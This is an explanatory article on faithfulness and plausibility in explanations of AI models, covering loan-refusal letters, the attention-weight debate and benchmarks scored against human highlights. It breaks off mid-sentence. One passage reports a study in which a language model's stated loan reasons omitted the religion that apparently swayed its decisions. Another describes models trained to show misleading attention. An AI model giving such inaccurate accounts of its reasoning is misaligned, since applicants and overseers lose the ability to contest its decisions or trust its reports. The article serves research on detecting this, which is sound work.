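# Faithfulness and Plausibility as Criteria for Explanations of AI Models

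## What the two criteria mean

An explanation of an AI model's output is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model produced that output. It is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing or reasonable. An explanation can have either property without the other.

A modern model learns its rules through training, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. A person cannot tell from those numbers why the model gave a particular output, but lenders and doctors who use such models want reasons. Researchers have built many methods for producing them, and a method can misdescribe how the model works and still produce reasons that people find convincing.

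### One loan model, four explanations

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The model learned from past loans and decides by postcode alone, refusing everyone from certain areas where earlier borrowers often failed to repay. An applicant from one of those areas is refused and gets a letter giving a reason. In the table below, only the letter changes.

| Reason in the letter | Faithful? | Plausible? |
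|---|---|---|
| "You live in an area where many earlier borrowers did not repay." | Yes | Yes |
| A printout of every number in the model | Yes | No |
| "Your income is too low for this loan." | No | Yes |
| "You applied on a Tuesday." | No | No |

The letter about the area may make the applicant angry, perhaps rightly, since an explanation can be plausible even when the decision it explains is unfair. But she knows what happened to her and can contest it.

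The printout example comes from Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods. They point out that a copy of all the model's numbers would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Their example of the opposite extreme is to ask people which facts they would use to make the decision, then present their answer as an explanation of the model. The letter about income is close to that, since a human loan officer would look at income.

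Courts and regulators have had to deal with these combinations. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment in an Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must get an intelligible description of the procedure "actually applied", and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. European law therefore requires both faithfulness and plausibility. American rules put more weight on faithfulness. Under the official interpretation published by the CFPB (the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator), a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes a passage requiring lenders to give the actual reason, for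 example the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, but the interpretation still stands, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out.

### Why the letter about income is the worst

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagined a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned.

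A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to check it. The applicant who is told that Tuesdays counted against her will complain, and someone will investigate. Her complaint won't settle the matter by itself because, as Lyu and colleagues note, an implausible explanation may be wrong, or the model may really work in that odd way. The applicant who is told that her income was too low has no reason to do anything except earn more, and the model will refuse her again when she returns with a higher salary. The same explanation may also satisfy an auditor looking for discrimination. American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, partly on the theory that people who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues observe that this works only if the reasons are faithful. Otherwise, a lender can disclose an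 innocuous reason when race or sex decided the case.

Something like the income letter happens with real language models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers and compared their decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair, only a sentence about religious affiliation differed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not give religion as a factor in either case. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the two decisions in a pair differed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. The effect is small, but few people reading the model's reasoning would have suspected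 it.

People are also easy to reassure. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes a model built to predict that every Black man will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. The 83 participants saw its predictions with varying amounts of detail, all of it correct and none of it revealing the rule. For example, the model's accuracy of 93.7% sounds impressive, but predicting a pass for everybody would have scored 94.8%. Participants who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the others, and reported more trust in it than those who saw the least. Nobody worked out the rule completely. The study was small, and participants' ratings of gender bias and overall bias did not differ significantly between the groups. It also tested irrelevant truths rather than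 false reasons. But it suggests that an explanation can become more plausible by including correct details that don't reveal how the model works.

In some settings, an explanation does not need to be faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, and a faithful explanation would have to include that, which would not help the student. Writing out 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 is much better, because the student wants to understand factorials, not the model. The income letter, by contrast, does harm because the applicant takes it as evidence about how the bank's model works.

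### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations of models are post-hoc, meaning that a separate step or method produces them for a model that already exists. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output, such as 0.7 for income and 0.1 for postcode. For text, researchers often display the scores as a heat map, with stronger colours on more important words. A rationale is a subset of the input text offered as the reason for a decision, such as one sentence from an applicant's covering letter. A human rationale is one that a person marked.

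A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a dozen if-then rules, built to imitate the original and explain it. Its fidelity is the degree to which its outputs match the original's. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines fidelity as one minus the average error between the two models, which in the simplest case is the share of inputs on which they agree. A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer, such as Claude's remarks about the debt-to-income ratio.

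Other explanations describe the inside of the network. A network processes an input in layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are called activations. Each activation comes from a single unit, called a neuron. A neuron label is a short description, usually in English, of what makes a neuron respond, such as "names of northern suburbs". Often the interesting pattern is spread across many neurons. A learned feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a weighted mixture of neurons, that researchers treat as a unit of meaning. They find these directions with tools like the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active parts at a time. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour.

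These numbers don't explain anything until a person gives them a meaning. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, call the numbers evidence and the meaning an interpretation. On their account, an explanation needs both, and people tend to interpret the evidence as they would interpret one another's behaviour, which can lead to an interpretation that is plausible but false of the model.

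The usual way to test such a reading is an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal state to see how the output responds. The loan model still refuses the applicant when only her income is doubled, but approves her when only her postcode is changed, so the letter about income is unfaithful. Looking at the activations alone would not have shown this, because a network can carry information that it never uses. The loan model might well compute something that tracks income without using it in the decision.

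### Where the distinction comes from

Bernease Herman drew an early version of the distinction in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), which separated descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. Herman mainly considered explanations that are themselves simple models. A descriptive explanation has the highest fidelity that its form allows, while a persuasive explanation gives up some fidelity to suit its audience. For instance, if a decision tree that imitates a model has 40 levels, a researcher may cut it off at 10 so that people can follow it.

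Herman worried that this kind of trimming would happen without anyone choosing it, but did not object to the trimming itself. Researchers test explanation methods on people, and people understand and trust models that match what they already expect. Methods that fit those expectations score well, the high scores get published, and other researchers copy the methods. After a few rounds, researchers have optimised for human preference while believing that they were improving transparency. Herman made this argument in a position paper, without an experiment. Agarwal and colleagues later made much the same complaint about language models, whose training rewards answers that human raters find coherent.

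Herman suggested two remedies. One is to build the most accurate explanation first, measure it, and only then simplify it, so that the cost of simplifying is visible. The other is to write the user's preferences into the objective that the explanation method optimises, with a term such as

$$C_{user}\sum_i \big(y_{user}(x_i)-\hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\big)^2.$$

Here $y_{user}(x_i)$ is the answer the user expects for input $x_i$, $\hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)$ is the answer the explanation gives, and $C_{user}$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. The term grows as the explanation departs from the user's expectations, so researchers can at least measure the pull towards persuasion. Herman conceded that finding out what users expect is expensive and never complete.

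Three years later, Jacovi and Goldberg standardized the terms for natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on getting computers to handle human language. Earlier papers had used "persuasiveness", "trustworthiness", "fidelity" and many other terms, often without making clear which property they meant. Jacovi and Goldberg defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both definitions and shares their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

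### What does not count as evidence of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg also give guidelines for evaluation. Researchers should state which of the two properties they are measuring. They should test a model even if its designers call it inherently interpretable, because that claim needs testing like any other. The remaining guidelines rule out kinds of evidence that researchers had been using.

When people judge the quality of an explanation, they are judging its plausibility, which is how convincing they find it. They cannot tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. This argument seems right for ordinary models, but researchers can test faithfulness when they control what the model learns. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments that relabel a set of film reviews at random and then change every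 article to "the" in the positive ones and "a" in the negative ones. A model that beats chance on those reviews must be using the articles, so an explanation that points to something else is wrong. The researchers can therefore check the explanation against a known fact about the model instead of relying on their impression of its quality.

Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude gold labels, the correct answers that people supply for a dataset, from tests of faithfulness. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, and gold labels reflect human assumptions about what the model should do. Suppose experienced loan officers mark the right decision on each application, and a researcher gives an explanation credit for pointing to that decision. The letter about income could then score higher than the letter about postcodes, even though the model uses only postcodes.

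The case against user performance is less obvious. In many studies, people do a task with a model's help, and researchers count an explanation as good if people do better with it. Jacovi and Goldberg argued against this with a hypothetical system that explains a text model's answers with heat maps. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.

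Suppose the model sorts 100 film reviews into positive and negative and gets 80 right. A user who always accepts its answer also gets 80 right. When shown heat maps, the user accepts the answer if the map highlights sensible-looking words like "plot" and "acting", and picks the other answer if it highlights commas. That user gets all 100 right. An experimenter who saw the jump from 80 to 100 might conclude that the explanations are excellent, even though the system drew every highlighted word at random. The maps are valuable as a signal of whether the model is right, but they are worthless as accounts of which words influenced the model, which is what a heat map is supposed to be.

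Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, and a real method could not detect when the model is wrong. But the argument only needs a correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right, because any such correlation will improve users' performance. A method might produce tidy heat maps on short, simple reviews and messy ones on long, sarcastic reviews, where the model also makes more mistakes. Users would do better with those maps, but their scores would not show whether the highlighted words had affected the model's output. A more direct check is to delete those words, run the model again, and compare the change in output with the change from deleting other words. Even that is a proxy, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that proxies rest on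 different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

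## Attention weights offered as explanations

From about 2015, NLP researchers often explained a model's answer with a heat map of its attention weights, numbers the model computes while producing that answer. In 2019, two papers disagreed about whether these heat maps were faithful, and much of the disagreement was about what to assume when testing faithfulness.

Take a model that reads a film review and decides whether it is positive. An encoder produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word. The attention mechanism then gives each word a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the model uses them to average the vectors. A final layer turns the average into a prediction:

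$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector for word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ holds the numbers in the final layer, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability.

People read the weights as explanations because each word has one, and a larger weight gives that word's vector a larger share of the average. The model itself also uses the weights, so they don't come from a separate post-hoc method that might misdescribe it. If "waste" has the largest weight in a hostile review, a reader might naturally conclude that "waste" made the model call the review negative.

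### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that conclusion on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and questions about short stories. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and carries information from one word to the next. They reasoned that if attention were faithful, it should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and a different set of weights should lead to a different prediction.

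They compared attention with two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. With the BiLSTM, the average correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. On a set of long film reviews from IMDb, the figure for gradients was 0.37. This means that, ties aside, attention and gradients put just under 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

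Jain and Wallace conceded that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are ground truth about the model, that unimportant words add noise to the correlation τ, and that there is no objective standard for how high τ should be. But noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was generally much higher than the correlation of either with attention. Attention also correlated better with gradients, between 0.48 and 0.84, when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

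That last result points to a likely cause. By the time a BiLSTM applies attention, the vector for one word already contains information about others. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a vector at the position of "movie" that is 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good", although a heat map would shade only "movie".

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while leaving the word vectors alone. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the prediction little, even when one word had started with most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within a small limit of its original value. For a positive-or-negative classifier, that limit was one percentage point of probability. They measured the difference between two sets of weights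 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the sets give weight to entirely different words. Many of the search results came close to that maximum. In one negative review, the search moved weight from "waste" to "was", but the model's probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01.

For example, suppose the review is "a dull film", and the final layer would score the three words' vectors −2, −6 and −4 if it received each alone. Splitting the attention weight equally between "a" and "dull" gives an average score of −4, and so does putting all the weight on "film". The prediction is the same even though the two heat maps highlight entirely different words.

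There were exceptions. When a model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shifting its attention to other words did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the discharge summary are almost enough to establish the diagnosis.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and chosen new ones for each text, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce the alternative heat maps. The average IMDb review in the dataset also has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number. Finding another solution is therefore unsurprising, and it does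 not make the original weights wrong, since attention might be one of several possible explanations.

They proposed other tests, using six of the classification datasets. In one, they retrained the model with equal weights on every word instead of learned weights. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On news articles F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights contributed almost nothing there, and a heat map of them could hardly explain much. On the diabetes task F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the strange heat maps that Jain and Wallace found for those patients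 less striking.

The central experiment trained whole models to be adversaries. Each adversary $a$ had to imitate the outputs of an ordinary base model $b$ while moving its attention away from the base model's. Its training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where TVD is the difference between the two predictions, KL is a measure of how far apart the two sets of weights are, and λ sets how much the second aim counts. One set of parameters now had to work for every text, which removes most of the freedom in the original search.

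Such models exist. On IMDb, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.405 while its predictions differed from the base model's by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can be manipulated, but that the per-text search made this look considerably easier than it is. Their full results seem more favorable to Jain and Wallace than that conclusion. With a larger λ, the IMDb divergence rose to 0.615, close to the maximum, and F1 was 0.905, against 0.902 for the base model. The diabetes model's F1, however, dropped from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646.

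Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the adversaries' weights were useful outside the models that produced them. They trained a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation, and gave it fixed weights from elsewhere. Its F1 scores were as follows.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
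| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights helped it less than equal weights did on both sets of film reviews, yet the adversary itself scored 0.905 on IMDb at the same λ. A plausible explanation is that the adversary had learned to store its prediction in the vectors of uninformative words and then attend to those vectors. If so, its heat map would correctly show which vectors it used, but would mislead anyone who assumed that each vector represented only its own word.

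This test is limited because F1 compares predictions with the correct labels. The table shows that ordinary attention picks out words that are useful for getting the right answer, but it does not show directly that the BiLSTM relied on those words. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude correct labels from tests of faithfulness for a similar reason.

Later work has mostly argued against using raw attention weights as explanations. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should use attention to measure the importance of each input word when other methods are designed for that purpose. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau thought that neither side of the 2019 debate had a solid theoretical basis, and worked out the mathematics for a one-layer attention model. In such a model, a word's contribution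 to the output is its weight multiplied by a value computed from its vector. Because that value may be large, tiny or negative, the weight alone cannot show whether the word counted for or against the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues concluded that post-hoc methods, despite their faults, give more insight than attention does.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention heat maps increase human trust and reliance. They assumed tasks where attention agrees with other importance measures, and still concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation. However, trust is evidence about plausibility rather than faithfulness.

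Some evidence supports using attention weights as explanations. Lyu and colleagues report that changing the attention between source and target text in translation models substantially alters the translation. Researchers have also made attention more faithful by training each word's vector to stay closer to the word itself. But researchers have trained models to show misleading attention, so a reassuring heat map is weak evidence about a model when there is reason to distrust its source.

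### Three assumptions beneath the tests

Jain and Wallace disagreed with their critics over similar heat maps because the two sides' tests made different assumptions about how a model's reasoning shows in its behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature but endorsed none of them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same outputs must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg group Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models under this assumption because each one imitates a base model's predictions but has different attention weights.

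Lyu and colleagues use sorting programs as a counterexample to the model assumption. Selection sort and insertion sort both turn the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and they agree on every other list, but they take different steps. Selection sort scans the whole list for the smallest number, moves it to the front and repeats the process on the rest. Insertion sort takes the numbers in turn and puts each in its place among those it has already taken. "It began by looking for the smallest number" is therefore a faithful explanation of selection sort but a false one of insertion sort. A method that satisfied the model assumption would have to give both programs the same explanation, and would miss a difference that an explanation of their steps should capture.

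Half of the assumption survives. Programs that follow the same steps do give the same outputs, so if a surrogate model disagrees with the original, it cannot be following the same steps. Perfect agreement proves much less. The adversaries are in the same position as the sorting programs. An adversary with different attention may really work differently, in which case both heat maps could be right about their own models. What the experiment does establish is that a model's predictions do not determine its attention, so nobody can infer from good predictions that the heat map must be the sensible one. (A single network may also admit several valid explanations, which is a separate difficulty.)

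The *prediction assumption* is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute it to Jain and Wallace, who kept the text fixed and found completely different heat maps that left the prediction nearly unchanged. Lyu and colleagues object with an example of two cat photographs that differ only in fur length. A model might recognise one cat by its body and the other by its ears, so a faithful explanation would have to differ between them.

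Jain and Wallace's experiment looks like a stricter test because the text did not change, but the model had computed only one of the two sets of weights. The experimenters supplied the other. For "a dull film", the model still split the weight between "a" and "dull", even if all of it could have gone to "film" without changing the prediction. That finding does refute a stronger reading of the heat map, that the prediction depended on those words getting the weight. The difference matters a great deal because most people who look at a heat map probably have the stronger reading in mind.

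The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps rely on something like it because they give every word its own score. Tests that delete words, including the leave-one-out measure in Jain and Wallace's comparison, do too. The assumption fails whenever words overlap or interact. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting just one of them may not change the output. Leave-one-out will then score both near zero, even though together they decided the outcome. Deletion can also produce a text unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone.

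### Why a yes-or-no verdict is unhelpful

All three assumptions have exceptions, so a determined researcher can use them to reject almost any method as unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that the literature had become a series of such rejections, of both attention and competing methods, and argued that this would continue as long as researchers treated faithfulness as all or nothing.

Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They argue that an explanation is an approximation, which must be much simpler than the model to be usable and therefore loses information. The model can reason in more ways than the explanations can describe, so for some inputs the explanation must differ from the model's actual reasoning. Finding one such input is easy but reveals little, because a method that is wrong once in 10,000 cases fails this test just as a method that is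 always wrong does. Proving that a method never fails would require checking nearly every possible input.

Losing information does not necessarily make an explanation unfaithful. "The model refused you because of your postcode" omits nearly everything about the computation but may still be true, and an explanation that claims so little can be right every time. Heat maps and most other explanations in use claim more, since they rank or score every part of the input, so the argument that losing information makes them unfaithful seems sound.

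Jacovi and Goldberg asked for definitions that would let researchers call a method *sufficiently* faithful to be useful, and suggested two ways faithfulness could vary by degree. One is across models and tasks, so a method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for answering questions. The attention experiments fit this well, because agreement with gradients was far higher for the simple encoder than for the BiLSTM, and the diabetes model resisted manipulation while the IMDb model did not.

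Reliability can also vary across inputs. A method that is unreliable overall might still be reliable for certain kinds of input, or for a single decision, much as a surrogate can have high fidelity near one input and low fidelity elsewhere. On the diabetes task, attention worked reasonably well as an explanation for patients the model judged to have the disease and poorly for the others, so a user could trust the heat maps only for the first group. This works only if the user can tell which group an input belongs to without knowing how the model reasoned about it. Here the prediction is enough, but the group won't always be so easy to identify.

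### How faithful is faithful enough?

An average may be the wrong quantity to set a threshold for. Suppose a bank's explanation method gives the true main reason for 97% of refusals. A developer looking for bugs would be happy with that rate. But if the bank refuses 100,000 people, 3,000 of them get a false reason. If most of those 3,000 come from one religious minority, a regulator would want to know, and the average wouldn't show this. So anyone setting a threshold has to say which inputs count and how bad each kind of error is, as well as choosing a number.

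A more basic difficulty is that "more faithful" may not have a single meaning. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of three established measures can rank two explanations in the opposite order from another of the three. In their lending example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. A missed payment adds 3 by itself, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. One common method, based on Shapley values, divides joint effects equally, assigning 2 to each half of the pair. A letter with room for two reasons would then list the missed payment and the enquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either item in the letter. Whether the letter gives the principal reasons depends on whether a reason means a share of the responsibility for the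 score or something the applicant could usefully change.

Recent work has adopted degrees of faithfulness more readily than a threshold for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* grades the outcome of its own check, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* averages its faithfulness scores over many inputs and over different amounts of removed text. Both approaches can show that one explanation did better than another on a given test, but neither establishes how well an explanation must do to be good enough.

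Shanklin and colleagues come closest to saying how to settle this. They argue that the general requirement of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation claims, which alternatives the claim covers and how strictly it must hold. People have to justify those choices by how they will use the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues applied this approach to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed for writing refusal letters. The law and the purpose of the letters gave them good grounds for comparing a refused applicant with someone who only just qualified, rather than with an ideal customer. They found no such grounds for deciding how to divide joint effects. They left the rules for scoring and averaging to future work, so they did not get as far as choosing a number, even for one kind of letter in one country.

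## Scoring explanations against text that people highlighted

Plausibility is easier to score than faithfulness. Researchers ask people to highlight the words in a text that justify the right answer, then measure how closely an explanation picks out the same words. Once people have marked the texts, a computer can score any number of methods against their highlights. The score is still a proxy for plausibility, because nobody checks whether the explanation convinces anyone.

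### The ERASER benchmark

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built the *ERASER* benchmark, a shared collection of test data and scoring rules, from seven datasets with human rationales. The last column gives Cohen's κ, which measures how well people agreed on what to highlight. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Dataset | Question for the model | Average length (words and punctuation marks) | Human agreement (κ) |
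|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome in a clinical trial? | 4,761 | Not measured |
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a Wikipedia article yes or no? | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does the source support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage correct? | 303 | 0.73 |
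| CoS-E | Which answer to a common-sense question is right? | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 16 | 0.74 |

These figures probably overstate the annotators' agreement slightly, because for three of the datasets DeYoung and colleagues compared each person with a majority vote that apparently included that person's own. The clinical trials have no figure because only one medical professional marked each article, which took 31 minutes on average.

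The instructions also shape the highlights. Many of the original annotators stopped once they had marked enough text to justify the answer, so DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive markings on parts of three datasets. In one sample of film reviews, the exhaustive markings covered 19% of the text, compared with about 7% for the original ones. An explanation can therefore score lower for pointing to genuine evidence that the original annotator left unmarked. In e-SNLI, when the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, annotators could highlight words only in the second.

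### Scoring one highlight

For example, a person reads the 20-word review "I wanted to like it, but the film is painfully slow and dull and my friends left before the end" and highlights the four words "painfully slow and dull". The model's explanation highlights the five words "film is painfully slow and". The two selections share three words.

Precision is the share of the words the model marked that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the words the person marked that the model also marked. F1 combines the two. Intersection over union (IOU) divides the number of words that both marked by the number that either marked.

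$$\text{precision}=\tfrac{3}{5}=0.60 \qquad \text{recall}=\tfrac{3}{4}=0.75$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.60\times 0.75}{0.60+0.75}\approx 0.67 \qquad \text{IOU}=\tfrac{3}{6}=0.50$$

ERASER counts a highlighted phrase as a match only if its IOU is above 0.5, so this one is a miss. If the model had left out "film", the IOU would have been 3/5, or 0.60, and the phrase would have matched. The benchmark reports an F1 score over matched phrases, called IOU F1, as well as the F1 over individual words.

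Some researchers prefer κ because F1 rises when people mark a large share of the text, even if the model highlights at random. In the example, the person and the model agree on 17 of the 20 words (85%), including the 14 that neither marked. Given how many words each marked, they would agree on 65% by chance, so κ is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.57.

Methods such as attention score every word instead of choosing a phrase. To evaluate them, ERASER gradually lowers the score a word needs to count as highlighted, records precision and recall at each step, and reports the area under the resulting curve (AUPRC). A random ordering of the words gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of words that people marked.

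### What the scores look like in practice

DeYoung and colleagues tested several models in which a selector picks words from the text and a predictor answers from those words alone. On film reviews, one such model, trained without human highlights, was usually right (F1 of 0.920), but the phrases it picked rarely matched the ones people had marked (IOU F1 of 0.012).

They also compared attention with LIME, a post-hoc method that alters a text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Attention agreed better with people on five of the seven datasets, but deleting LIME's top-scoring words lowered the model's confidence more on all seven. Agreement with people and effect on the model differed most on the clinical trials. Attention had an AUPRC of 0.506 there, against 0.014 for random scores, yet deleting its top-scoring words did not lower the model's confidence at all. The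 model was poor at that task, which left less for any method to find, but deleting the words that gradients scored highest did lower its confidence slightly.

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) applied the same scores to 20,148 social media posts. Three online workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and two or three people then highlighted the words that could justify the majority's label. Among the models trained on labels alone, BERT, a language model widely used at the time, was the most accurate but had the lowest IOU F1. In one example, its highlights included several of the words people had marked, but it labelled the post offensive when the annotators had labelled it hateful.

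More recent language models can quote the words that support their answers. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares such quotations with human highlights. Its revised version covers four small open models, including Gemma3 and Qwen3 from 2025. On English film reviews, agreement was mostly moderate, with κ between 0.4 and 0.6. For Mistral, another of the four, κ fell to just over 0.3 on Danish and Italian reviews, although the model classified them almost as well as the English ones. Across the three tasks studied, agreement depended heavily on the length of the text and the difficulty of the question.

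### What high agreement establishes

A high score means that an explanation picks out words that people consider relevant to the correct answer, but the model may not have used those words. For example, a method that ignored the model and highlighted every word found in a dictionary of praise and criticism would score well on film reviews for any model, even one that used none of those words.

Agreement with human highlights is also a poor measure of faithfulness when a model is right for a bad reason. Suppose a model correctly classifies a review as negative because the review names a director whose films critics usually dislike. If people highlighted only the word "dull", a faithful explanation that marked only the director's name would score zero, while an unfaithful one that marked "dull" could get a perfect score.

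Faithful explanations of a model's mistakes also lose points, because human rationales justify the correct label. In some datasets, the organisers told annotators beforehand what that label was. If a model classifies a hostile review as positive, a faithful explanation should point to something that no careful reader would highlight. Brandl and Eberle avoided this problem with film reviews and news articles about forced labour by asking for highlights only when the model had answered correctly. That makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves explanations of the model's errors untested.

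Human highlights are also an uncertain standard because annotators disagree. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark evidence for and against claims about climate change, and agreement between them averaged only κ = 0.36. One claim was that the polar bear population had been growing, but it included no place or start date, so it was often unclear whether a sentence was relevant. Researchers usually handle such disagreement by keeping the words that at least about half the annotators marked, so the combined highlight may not match any one person's.

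A highlight is a poor standard for scoring explanations if it justifies a wrong label, and sometimes the labels are doubtful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model that appeared to misclassify 597 of 1,922 posts from HateXplain. Two specialists reviewed only those 597 posts and found problems in 335 of them, such as posts labelled normal that contained slurs aimed at a group. It is not known how many labels were wrong among the posts where the model and the annotators agreed.

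### The case for the measure

Agreement still matters, partly because people have to understand an explanation to use it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, treats plausibility as one quality among several, one that helps users understand and adopt an explanation. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) goes a little further and suggests that similarity to human rationales may be desirable for some uses even when the explanation does not perfectly match the network's reasoning.

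Human rationales can also help to train a model. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained a text classifier's attention on human rationales, and human judges thought the resulting explanations supported its decisions better than those from ordinary attention. This is evidence only about plausibility, but Mathew and colleagues found that the model's decisions improved too. When they trained BERT's attention on human highlights, accuracy rose slightly, from 0.690 to 0.698, and the model got better at telling abusive posts from harmless ones that mentioned the same community. Yet its attention agreed less with human highlights, with AUPRC falling from 0.778 to 0.626, so a model's decisions can improve even when its explanations score worse for plausibility. The same training raised the AUPRC of a simpler network from 0.643 to 0.841.

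The strongest reason, in my view of the evidence, concerns how a model ought to decide.

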